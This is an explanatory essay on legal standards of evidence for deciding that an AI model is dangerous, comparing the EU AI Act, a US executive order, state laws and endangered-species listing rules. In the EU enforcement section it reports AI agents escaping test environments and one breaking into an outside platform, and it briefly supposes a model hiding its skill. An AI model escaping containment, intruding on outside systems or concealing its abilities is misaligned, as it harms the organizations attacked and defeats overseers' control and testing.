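# Evidentiary standards for deciding that an AI model is dangerous

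## What does it mean to set a standard of evidence for a dangerous AI model?

A standard of evidence, in the broad sense, is the set of rules for how strong a case must be before an official may act on a disputed fact. Courts and agencies have long had such rules for securities fraud, disability benefits and endangered wildlife. Governments and AI companies now also attach consequences to what an AI model can do. They usually do this by setting a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, for example at cyberattack, at which duties or restrictions begin. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such thresholds in their safety frameworks. Some laws now use them too. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, testers run a capability evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do in a given domain.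 An official finding that the model has reached the threshold is called a determination.

Regulators ultimately care about harm, not ability. US aviation authorities can define their limit in terms of harm. A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider this kind of limit more principled for AI too, but they judge current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on. They recommend relying mainly on capability, which testers can measure more easily. Someone must then judge what harm a model with a given capability is likely to cause.

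Suppose Congress has told an agency to keep off the market any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack with little human help. The agency tests a new model on ten simulated company networks, and the model takes over three of them. The developer objects that nobody was defending the simulated networks and that the testers gave the model hacking tools no customer would get. It adds that in its own tests the model never got past the first machine. The agency has thirty days to decide. By the deadline, its staff have read all the evidence and think it as likely as not that the model can carry out such an attack.

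The case is invented, but it resembles a real one. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" after classified tests of their cyber abilities. The consequences are milder than in the invented case, because the order does not authorize mandatory licensing (Mayer Brown, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). The evidentiary problem is much the same. One criticism, made in a memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), is that developers cannot examine the tests, and that the NSA both helps to set the threshold and decides which models have crossed it.

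### Five rules and one disputed model

What happens to a model depends on its test results and on five rules that people often conflate: which evidence counts, who bears the burden of proof, how convinced the agency must be, how fully it must explain its decision, and how closely a court reviews that decision. Changing any one of these rules can change the outcome, even if the other four stay the same.

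A standard of evidence has to settle which evidence the agency may count. All three break-ins came from runs with the added tools. If the agency may count only what the model does in customers' hands, the break-ins are excluded and the even split becomes a clear finding that the model is not dangerous. If it may also commission a contractor to try harder, it could find the model dangerous. (Testers call this effort to draw out a model's full ability elicitation, and how far its results can be trusted is a separate scientific question.) The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, generally allows "any oral or documentary evidence" in formal agency hearings, and the agency mostly has to exclude what is irrelevant or repetitive. The think tank IAPS noted that Executive Order 14409 does not specify which factors will inform the director's finding.

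The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is insufficient or evenly split. Given the same inconclusive test results, a model goes on sale if the agency bears the burden, but stays off the market if the developer has to show that it is below the threshold. In formal hearings, Congress put the burden on whoever proposes the rule or order, unless another statute provides otherwise. The Supreme Court read that in 1994 to mean that the proponent loses a tie, according to LexPlug's case summary, *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries*. A developer can also take on the burden voluntarily, as Anthropic once did. Under the policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), its chief executive and a responsible officer had to decide whether the company had "sufficiently established that we are unlikely to reach the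 Capability Threshold". The Federation of American Scientists memo would let outside assessors report a model as "undetermined", but it leaves the NSA director to decide what follows from that result and so, in effect, which side bears the burden.

The standard of proof is how convinced the agency must be that a model is dangerous. Suppose the agency bears the burden of proof. If it must find the danger more likely than not, evenly balanced evidence is not enough, but if it needs only reasonable grounds for believing in the danger, such evidence probably is enough.

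The burden and standard of proof also interact. If the staff are 60 percent confident that the model is over the line, rather than evenly split, a "more likely than not" standard keeps the model off the market whoever bears the burden, because the agency can prove the danger and the developer cannot disprove it. Under a standard of about 75 percent, neither side can prove its case, so the burden decides the outcome. The choice of burden may therefore matter more than the choice of standard, even if a legislature spends more time debating the standard.

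Suppose the agency restricts the model under a reasonable-grounds rule and tells the developer only that testing has shown the model exceeds the threshold. Where the law requires reasons, a court will probably reject that explanation, even if the finding is correct. The court could well uphold the same finding on the same evidence if the agency had described the ten networks, answered the point about the missing defenders and explained why tool-assisted runs predict what real attackers would do. Agencies that rely on mathematical models already have to set out their assumptions and methods and defend whatever a critic challenges, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. A benchmark score seems close enough to a mathematical model for a court to expect something similar.

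Finally, a court may review the restriction. Suppose the judge, after reading all the evidence, thinks the developer's argument is slightly stronger than the agency's. A judge who can decide the question afresh will overturn the restriction, but one who can ask only whether a reasonable official could have reached the agency's conclusion will uphold it.

### Two ladders

Lawyers rank standards of proof by how strong the evidence must be. The lowest standard relevant here is reasonable grounds, which usually means specific facts that would lead a sensible person to believe a claim, whether or not it is more likely than not to be true. How demanding this standard is varies between statutes. Next is preponderance of the evidence, which means the claim is more likely than not to be true. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard still. Courts have not fixed a number for it, and the 75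 percent above is only a common rule of thumb.

Preponderance of the evidence is the default standard in American civil cases. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over grocery salesmen's overtime. The Court said the exceptions are cases where a statute or the Constitution requires a higher standard and, rarely, cases where the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual, such as stripping someone of citizenship. Keeping one company's product off the market is not much like that. The justices also unanimously rejected the salesmen's argument that their employer should face a higher standard because it controlled much of the evidence. AI developers likewise hold most of the evidence about their models, so a legislature that wants them to meet a higher standard for that reason will have to write it into the law.

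"Arbitrary and capricious" and "substantial evidence" are standards of review, which determine how closely a court examines an agency's decision afterwards. They may sound like standards of proof, perhaps low ones, but a standard of proof sets how sure the agency must be when it decides. A judge who upholds a finding of danger under either standard of review has found only that the agency was entitled to conclude that the model is dangerous, not that the model is in fact dangerous.

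The confusion is partly the fault of Congress, which used "substantial evidence" in its rules for both agency hearings and court review. The Supreme Court distinguished the two uses in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). The Securities and Exchange Commission had found fraud by a preponderance of the evidence and permanently barred a fund manager from associating with investment advisers. He argued that so severe a penalty, based on circumstantial evidence, required clear and convincing proof. Seven justices disagreed. They held that in the section on formal hearings, the phrase sets a standard of proof, and that the standard is preponderance, so the agency must weigh the evidence and decide for the side it favors. In the section on court review, the same phrase bars the judge from weighing the evidence. The judge asks only whether the record contains what "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate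 to support a conclusion".

The substantial-evidence test is not demanding, as the Supreme Court's *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) shows. A government expert testified at a disability hearing that the economy had 240,000 jobs for bench assemblers and 120,000 for sorters. She based the figures partly on her own surveys, which she refused to hand over. The Court voted six to three to reject a rule that such testimony can never be substantial evidence. An agency that keeps its cyber tests secret will surely cite the case, but it should do so carefully. The majority also held that a refusal can count against an expert, and called disclosure the better practice. It noted that a claimant can often probe an expert's testimony by cross-examination, whereas a developer facing a classified benchmark may have nobody to cross-examine.

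### What a court does with the finding

The rules for court review come mostly from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions and how people challenge them. A challenger needs a real injury and a final agency action, and the act doesn't cover some decisions. Once a case is properly in court, the judge normally looks only at the administrative record, meaning the documents the agency had when it decided. This makes the thirty days important for the developer in the invented case, because a better experiment finished in the third month will not help it in that lawsuit.

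Under Section 706 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, a court may set aside an agency's action on six grounds. Four are that the action is arbitrary or capricious, violates a constitutional right, exceeds the agency's legal authority or skips a required procedure. The fifth is that findings from a formal hearing lack substantial evidence. The sixth applies in the few cases where the court tries the facts itself, and is that the facts do not support the action. Most regulatory decisions do not come out of formal hearings, so arbitrary-and-capricious review usually matters most. The difference between it and substantial-evidence review may not matter much. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) calls the gap in the amount of evidence required "nominal".

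Judges do not give agencies such latitude on questions of law. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, they have decided for themselves what a statute means. In the invented case, a court would defer substantially to the agency on whether the model took over three networks, but would decide for itself whether taking over an undefended network is a "serious cyberattack" under the act.

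An agency that loses in court usually gets another try. The court can remand the decision, which sends it back for more work or better reasons, and can also vacate it, which cancels it. If the court remands without vacating, the restriction stays in force while the agency repairs its reasoning. When a product's maker may replace it within months, whether the court vacates the restriction could matter more than the eventual ruling. A court can also postpone an agency's action while the case is pending, to prevent irreparable injury.

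### The seatbelt case

The test for arbitrariness comes chiefly from the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seatbelts, expecting airbags in 60 percent of new cars. By 1981 the carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent, and most of these belts were a type that drivers could unhook and leave unhooked. The department's safety agency concluded that it could no longer predict enough benefit to justify the cost of roughly $1 billion. It withdrew the whole requirement, and insurers sued.

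Justice White's opinion named four failings that make a decision arbitrary. One is relying on factors that Congress did not mean the agency to consider. The Congressional Research Service gives a later example, in which an immigration board decided who could seek relief from deportation by comparing statutory provisions in a way that had nothing to do with the merits of deporting anyone. Another failing is entirely ignoring an important aspect of the problem. This was the plainest fault in the seatbelt case. If detachable belts were useless, the obvious answer was to require airbags, and all nine justices agreed that the agency was at fault for not having written one sentence about that option.

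An explanation may also contradict the evidence. The agency had feared that non-detachable belts would anger the public as much as an earlier device that stopped the car from starting until the driver buckled up. But these belts did not interfere with driving, and the evidence in the agency's file contradicted its fear. Finally, a decision may be too implausible to attribute to a difference of opinion or to expertise. The seatbelt case has no clear example of this, but an AI agency could make such a decision by treating a model's failure on all ten networks, with no other evidence, as proof that the model was hiding its skill.

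The Supreme Court's treatment of uncertainty matters more for AI. The industry argued that "substantial uncertainty" about a rule's benefits justified dropping it. Justice White accepted that an agency may act under serious uncertainty, even without direct evidence for its conclusion, if the record supports the doubt and the agency explains it. The agency cannot merely cite "substantial uncertainty", and it should generally also explain why it is acting before looking for more evidence. Its lawyers cannot supply missing reasons later in court. Even under a settled test, judges can still disagree about how much explanation is enough. Four justices would have accepted the agency's explanation about detachable belts, which the majority rejected, as adequate though "by no means a model".

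The test also applies when an agency lifts a restriction on a model. The agency has to give reasons, just as it did when it imposed the restriction, although courts may review an initial refusal to act less strictly. Losing in court did not permanently limit the department's choices. It reconsidered and, according to a later Justice Department brief, required automatic protection, phased in over four years from September 1986.

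### Why compare a model with a species?

Researchers seeking precedents for AI regulation have mostly looked at agencies other than the wildlife service. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) searched across federal agencies and scored them on measures such as the share of staff with doctorates and the size of their fines against large companies. The Environmental Protection Agency scored far above the others, and bank, nuclear and space-launch regulators were also near the top. The wildlife service was not among the high scorers selected. But these measures identify agencies that resemble a future AI regulator as an organization, while the question here is about a type of decision.

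Deciding whether to list a species under the Endangered Species Act poses an evidence problem unusually close to that of deciding whether an AI model is dangerous. Officials must say whether a species has crossed a legal threshold of risk, which is being in danger of extinction or likely to become so. They work to a deadline and must use the "best scientific and commercial data available", which is often a few incomplete surveys that experts interpret differently. Landowners and industry sue if the species is listed, and conservation groups sue if it is not. Fifty years of these lawsuits have produced a large body of rulings on how much evidence is enough.

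The comparison with species has limits, because an AI model can gain new abilities when someone gives it better software, and the company that owns it holds most of the data about it. A model can also go on sale or leak while an agency is writing up its finding, whereas most species decline over years.

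## Which laws already depend on what an AI model can do?

Of the laws governments had adopted by December 2026, the European Union's AI Act is closest to the invented case, because it attaches binding duties to an official finding about a model's capabilities. The American executive order provides for a finding but imposes almost no duties. California, New York and Illinois impose duties but mostly leave developers to judge what their own models can do. The model that took over three of ten undefended networks would therefore be treated quite differently under EU, US federal and California law.

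### The EU's presumption

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and puts heavier duties on those "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples of such risk, including making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and losing control of an autonomous model. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online copy of the amended Act, a model is in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", assessed with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

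The Act's preamble defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This threshold is relative, unlike "can carry out a serious cyberattack". A model can meet it without anyone showing that it can do a particular harmful thing, and an unchanged model can drop below it once competitors improve. The drafters assumed that the most capable models carry the largest risks, which is plausible but not a finding about any one model.

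In practice, the Act classifies models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold, while one with 120 billion parameters and the same data would exceed it. Under the Act's preamble, computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data also counts, so the smaller model could still exceed the threshold before release.

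The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, but the consolidated text of July 27 still has the 10^25 figure.

### Why legislators count operations

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, so duties based on compute can start before there is a model to evaluate. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. A compute count is also harder to dispute than an evaluation result, because it doesn't depend on how hard the testers tried. Large training runs are expensive, so a compute threshold spares most small developers. More compute has also generally produced more capable models.

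But regulators care about what a model can do, and compute only measures how much calculation went into training it. Suppose better training methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. An ability that took 10^25 operations in 2024 would take a quarter of that in 2026, so a model that had it could stay under the threshold. A small model trained on biological sequences might also be dangerous in one narrow field, even if its training used a tiny fraction of the threshold compute.

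Training compute also leaves out much of what happens after training. The developer in the invented case complained that the testers had given its model hacking tools. Those tools don't change the model's training compute, and neither do the time it may spend on a problem, the safeguards around it or the number of people who use it.

The threshold also includes too many models. The Act is meant to single out the most advanced ones, but as computing gets cheaper, more models pass 10^25 while falling well short of them. The European Commission notes in its guidance that it can change the figure or add other thresholds. It has also paid for research on the problem. *New JRC collection* (2025), from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, describes six expert reports on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds.

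These faults seem tolerable in a first screen. If the screen wrongly catches a model, its developer has to do extra paperwork and can try to rebut the presumption. A dangerous model below the threshold is a bigger problem, and the Act relies on the Commission's power to designate models individually to deal with it.

### Designation below the line

Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, lists the criteria for individual designation. The Commission must consider the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of benchmarks and evaluations, the model's effect on the EU market and its number of registered users. Evaluations include how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use, so the tool-assisted break-ins in the invented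 case would be relevant evidence, whatever their weight.

Some of the criteria have nothing to do with ability. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model, so a mediocre but widely used model could be a candidate. The annex sets no weights, minimum score or standard of proof. The lack of a standard of proof probably helps the Commission, because EU courts have often let regulators act on incomplete science as a precaution.

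Under Article 90, a scientific panel of outside experts can start the process by sending a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The panel may do this if it has "reason to suspect" that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. "Reason to suspect" is among the lowest standards of proof. The panel must describe the facts and give reasons, and a simple majority of its members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The Commission does not have to act on an alert.

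The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026. Its report on their November meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, describes questions they had contributed for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that breached containment. It mentions no alert or designation.

### How a developer can fight the label

A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold may argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer bears the burden of proof. Its argument must be "sufficiently substantiated", and if it cannot demonstrate that the model poses no systemic risk, the Commission must reject the argument and the model keeps its systemic-risk status.

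The dispute in the invented case was only about hacking, but an EU developer would presumably also have to address weapons, loss of control and any other systemic risk the Commission considers relevant. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's 2025 guidelines require the developer to base its case on the model's capabilities. Evidence that the model usually refuses harmful requests may not help much, since a model can refuse to do something it is able to do. A general complaint that the 10^25 threshold is out of date also doesn't seem to count as a "specific characteristic" of one model.

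For a model that the Commission designates under Annex XIII, the text does not put the same burden on the developer. The developer can also ask for a reassessment from six months after the decision if it has detailed and objective new reasons. In the invented case, the better experiment that came too late for the American lawsuit might support such a request. Six months is a long wait, though, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. Article 52 does not extend this right to reassessment to models classified under the compute presumption.

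The developer can also ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision, normally within two months. Losing the case does not necessarily take the model off the market. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists assessing and mitigating risks and reporting incidents among the extra duties. Much of the evidence about danger therefore still comes from the company. Most developers of the top models have signed a code of practice on how to carry out these duties, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

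### From a label to a recall

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, either to investigate systemic risks or to judge compliance when the developer's information is insufficient. The Office may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets this access extend to everything the developer's own employees can access, including the model's weights (the learned values that make up the model). It also lets the European Commission order the developer to switch off logging, so that the developer can't see which tests the evaluators run.

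These powers address a weakness of capability evaluations. A tester who can only send questions to a finished product may miss abilities that further training or better tools would bring out. With access to the weights, the Commission's experts can try to bring out these abilities. The developer may object to an expert who lacks independence, and the Commission must consider any contracts the expert had with AI companies over at least the previous twelve months.

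Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures that reduce a systemic risk at EU level if the evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The three break-ins might well be enough, even with the staff evenly split, because the test looks closer to reasonable grounds than to a preponderance of the evidence. Oddly, the article sets no such test for the harsher step of restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, which the Commission may request simply "where necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect stronger evidence for a recall than for a new safeguard, but the article does not require it.

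The 2026 regulation lets the Commission act sooner, through interim measures that include keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other protected interests. The Commission needs a prima facie finding that the developer infringed the Act, meaning there is enough evidence to support the finding unless someone rebuts it. This power might therefore not cover a company that followed every rule and still built an alarming model.

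Developers have more chance to respond than under the American order. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer also receives the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full versions. For other measures, the Act's preamble, in the copy published by Springlex (2024), adopts procedural rights from the EU's product-surveillance law. That law generally requires officials to state the exact grounds for a measure and to hear from the company before imposing it.

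The enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the AI Office's first formal requests to August 24. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to September 1 and counts more than 30 recipients. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

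The first formal cases under the EU AI Act may concern conduct more than capability. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the AI Office could open them in December 2026 or January 2027. Both companies' agents had escaped test environments and reached outside organizations, and OpenAI's had broken into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. A break-in at a real company is strong evidence of hacking ability, and the usual objection about undefended networks does not apply. However, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

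### Executive Order 14409

The American order sets up official tests that developers can decline. As printed in the Federal Register, it gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA sixty days to develop the classified tests and determine the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials. Read strictly, that phrase could refer only to setting the threshold, not to deciding whether a given model is covered, but commentators have generally taken the director to decide both. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, not a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

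Under the order, only cyber ability counts, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The order sets no standard of proof and does not require the director to give reasons.

The process normally starts when a developer asks whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The public release may come later still. A finding that a model qualifies could also bring its developer customers, because another part of the order directs officials to help federal agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

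The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers do not take part, if the criteria are narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would make those systems a target.

A developer that disagrees with the NSA's assessment has few ways to challenge it. The order lets officials share their assessments "as appropriate", but gives nobody a right to see the test. It provides for no appeal or second test, and it states that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so a lawsuit would have to rest on some other law. The developer can refuse to take part, but refusing may carry risks. In June 2026 the same administration used an export-control letter to make Anthropic suspend access to a model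 with advanced cyber capabilities.

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for its release. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the framework, but the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Companies that know the test can prepare for it, which gives them an advantage over developers who may be unable even to tell whether their models are likely to qualify.

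The position had not changed by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether developers in it may share models with foreign governments. Its full title calls the system "de facto" licensing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to rely on faith in the institutions making such decisions. Keeping the test tasks secret is easy to defend, since publishing them would let developers train for them and could give attackers useful information. It is harder to see why the rules on the burden of proof or the right to a retest need to be secret.

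### State laws: the developer as judge

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier" models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue threshold is meant to spare companies that could not easily afford to comply. It does not measure how dangerous a model is, so a small company with a very capable model has fewer duties.

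A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes an explanation of how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk by the harm a single incident could cause, roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, where the incident involves, for example, a weapon of mass destruction or an AI cyberattack. But the company chooses its own capability thresholds, runs or commissions its own tests, and publishes a summary. It also reports serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. No official has to find that the model is dangerous, and this law gives no official the power to keep it off the market.

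In the invented case, a Californian developer could release the model after applying its own threshold to its own test, in which the model never got past the first machine. The state would have a case if the company had broken its own framework or misled the public about the risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law excuses statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a court might still examine the tests. But it would be judging whether the company was honest and reasonable about its evidence, which it could have been even if the model turned out to be dangerous.

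The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To enforce that ban, the state would have had to prove that the model itself created such a risk. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, with the same emphasis on compute, revenue and disclosure. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also depends mainly on compute, revenue and disclosure.

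A decent argument for this approach is that developers know their models best, and a state with few AI specialists would struggle to second-guess them. Disclosure also creates a written record that regulators and courts can use later. But this approach lets a developer decide whether its own model is dangerous, even though the developer has the most to lose from that finding.

### Bills in Congress

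Some federal proposals would give more of this judgment to officials. The Great American AI Act would set up transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service. On July 9, 2026, it was still a discussion draft and had not been formally introduced. A separate bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Such an order would be much closer to the restriction in the invented case than anything in Executive Order 14409, so it would matter a great deal whether the statute required officials to find that a model was dangerous or only to have reasonable grounds for believing it.

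Senators Schatz and Warner introduced another bill on September 24. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and set civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

The table compares the rules that governments have already adopted.

| | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14409 | State laws (details from California's SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
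| Who decides | The Commission; developers must notify it of their own models | The NSA director, after consulting other officials | The developer |
| What triggers the decision | More than 10^25 training operations, other evidence of high-impact capabilities, or a Commission inquiry, sometimes after a panel alert | Normally a developer's request | More than 10^26 training operations; the main duties also require revenue above $500 million |
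| What evidence the text requires | Compute is enough for the presumption; otherwise benchmarks or the Annex XIII criteria, with no stated standard of proof | Results of a classified cyber benchmark, with no stated standard of proof | Whatever the developer's published framework calls for |
| What follows | Risk assessment, mitigation and incident reporting; after further steps, possibly fines or a recall | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Publication and incident reporting; penalties for violations |
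| How a developer can contest it | Rebut the presumption, seek reassessment of a designation after six months, or sue in the EU courts | No appeal in the order and no enforceable rights under it | Defend itself in court if the attorney general seeks a penalty |

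## What does "best available science" require in a species listing?

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 has more detailed rules on evidence than any of these AI laws. Two agencies, which courts call "the services", decide which species it protects. The Fish and Wildlife Service handles land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service handles marine species and fish such as salmon that move between rivers and the sea. The services must use the "best scientific and commercial data available", and courts read this mostly as a requirement to decide with the data they have.

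### What the services must find

A species is endangered if it is "in danger of extinction throughout all or ...", and threatened if it is "likely to become an endangered species within the foreseeable future". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes both definitions.

The services must also trace the risk to at least one of five factors in Section 4 of the Act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Determination of endangered species and threatened species*. These are damage to habitat or range, overuse (by hunters or collectors, for example), disease or predation, inadequate existing regulation, and any other natural or manmade factor. The last factor is so broad that the list excludes very little.

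Appeals courts read "likely" in the definition of a threatened species as "more likely than not", which is something like a preponderance test. The definition of an endangered species doesn't specify a probability. A species can qualify as threatened even if its extinction is improbable, because it only has to be likely to become endangered.

### From petition to listing

Anyone can petition a service to list a species, and a service can also start a review itself. Within 90 days, where practicable, the service must decide whether the petition presents substantial information that listing "may be warranted". Under the services' regulations, the test is whether a reasonable person would conclude this after an impartial scientific review. This is a low standard, similar to the "reason to suspect" that allows the EU's scientific panel to send an alert. But a successful petition has a stronger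 effect than an alert, because the service must then carry out a full review.

In the full review, the service has 12 months from receiving the petition to decide whether listing *is* warranted. It can answer yes, no, or "warranted but precluded", meaning that the species qualifies but others are more urgent. Some species have spent many years in that last category.

If the answer is yes, the service publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and normally has a year to issue a final one. It can extend that deadline by up to six months to gather more data if there is substantial disagreement about whether the data are sufficient or accurate. Under the regulations, the disagreement has to be among scientists who know the species, so a landowner's objection is not enough by itself. When the extension ends, the service must either list the species or withdraw the proposal.

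Congress also requires the service to withdraw a proposal if the evidence falls short, and the service can't propose the listing again without sufficient new information. In effect, the burden of proof is on whoever argues for listing, and a species that nobody has studied properly will probably stay unprotected.

These deadlines add up to two and a half years at most, but the services often miss them. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Alleged Trump Policy Against Protecting Wildlife Under Endangered Species Act* (2026) counts three species that the Fish and Wildlife Service has protected in President Trump's second term, all under court order. The average since 1973 is 34 a year. The center, a campaign group, is suing over delays that include an overdue decision on the eastern hellbender, a large salamander. It alleges a deliberate policy of refusing to list species,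 but no court has ruled on that claim yet. Still, judging by the numbers, an agency can avoid an unwelcome finding by leaving its decision unfinished, without disputing the evidence.

### Emergency listing

The ordinary process is too slow for a collapsing species. If an emergency poses a significant risk to a species' well-being, a service can list the species immediately, without a comment period, as long as it publishes detailed reasons and notifies the states concerned. The listing lapses after 240 days unless the service has completed the ordinary procedure by then. The service must withdraw the listing sooner if it concludes that the listing lacks substantial evidence.

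The Fish and Wildlife Service used this power in August 1989 for desert tortoises in the Mojave, where a respiratory disease was spreading. Las Vegas was growing into the tortoise's habitat, and the city and other opponents asked the courts to suspend the listing. In *City of Las Vegas v. Lujan* (1989), the federal appeals court in Washington refused, accepting that the service could investigate and explain its decision less thoroughly than usual in an emergency. The permanent listing followed in April 1990, just as the 240 days ran out, and classified the tortoise as threatened, the lower category.

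The emergency rule can therefore rest on weaker evidence, but it lasts only for a limited time. The agency in the hypothetical AI case cannot make a temporary decision of this kind.

### What "best" forbids

The usual reading of "best" also comes from the tortoise case. The opponents thought the evidence was too weak. The court replied that the data rule only stops officials from "disregarding available scientific evidence that is in some way better" than what they used. Officials must rely even on inconclusive data at that stage.

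"Best" is a comparative term, so a poor survey is the best available data if nobody has done a good one. Someone who challenges a listing under this rule has to point to better evidence that the service overlooked. The service must still reason rationally, so a decision based on weak data can fail on other grounds, but the data rule sets almost no minimum quality. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described that minimum as "very low indeed". It cited a 2017 appeal about sea turtles, in which the marine service did not have to consider climate change because it lacked the data to make a credible projection.

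In the same California ruling, from March 2026, the court struck down one of several regulations that environmental groups had challenged. The regulation let the services count only effects that were "reasonably certain to occur" when they judged whether a federal project would harm a species already on the list. The Act's test is whether harm is likely, and under this regulation the services would have excluded good evidence of likely but not reasonably certain effects without weighing it.

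Another regulation, on threatened species, extends the "foreseeable future" as far as the services can make "reasonably reliable predictions". The groups argued that this also broke the best-data rule. Here the court disagreed, because the services still had to look at all the evidence before deciding whether the threats were likely enough.

So the services may judge a piece of evidence weak, but they may not exclude it by definition. An AI agency under the same rule could give the three tool-assisted break-ins little weight if the tools were unrealistic, but it could not adopt a policy of ignoring all tool-assisted tests, at least if those tests were among the best evidence it had.

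### What "available" does not require

The Queen Charlotte goshawk nests in the old forests of southeast Alaska, where logging was removing its habitat. Conservationists petitioned to list the bird in 1994, and the Fish and Wildlife Service refused. Nobody had a reliable count of the goshawks, so a district judge ordered the service to produce one. In *Southwest Center for Biological Diversity v. Babbitt* (2000), the D.C. Circuit reversed that order because the Endangered Species Act refers to "available" data and the service had no duty to conduct its own studies. The district court still had to decide whether the existing data supported the refusal.

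The data were thin for both the tortoise and the goshawk, but only the tortoise got protection, and the rule permitted both results. "Best available" is therefore a poor guide to how a close case will be decided. Its main effect is to prevent either side from stalling a decision by demanding another study.

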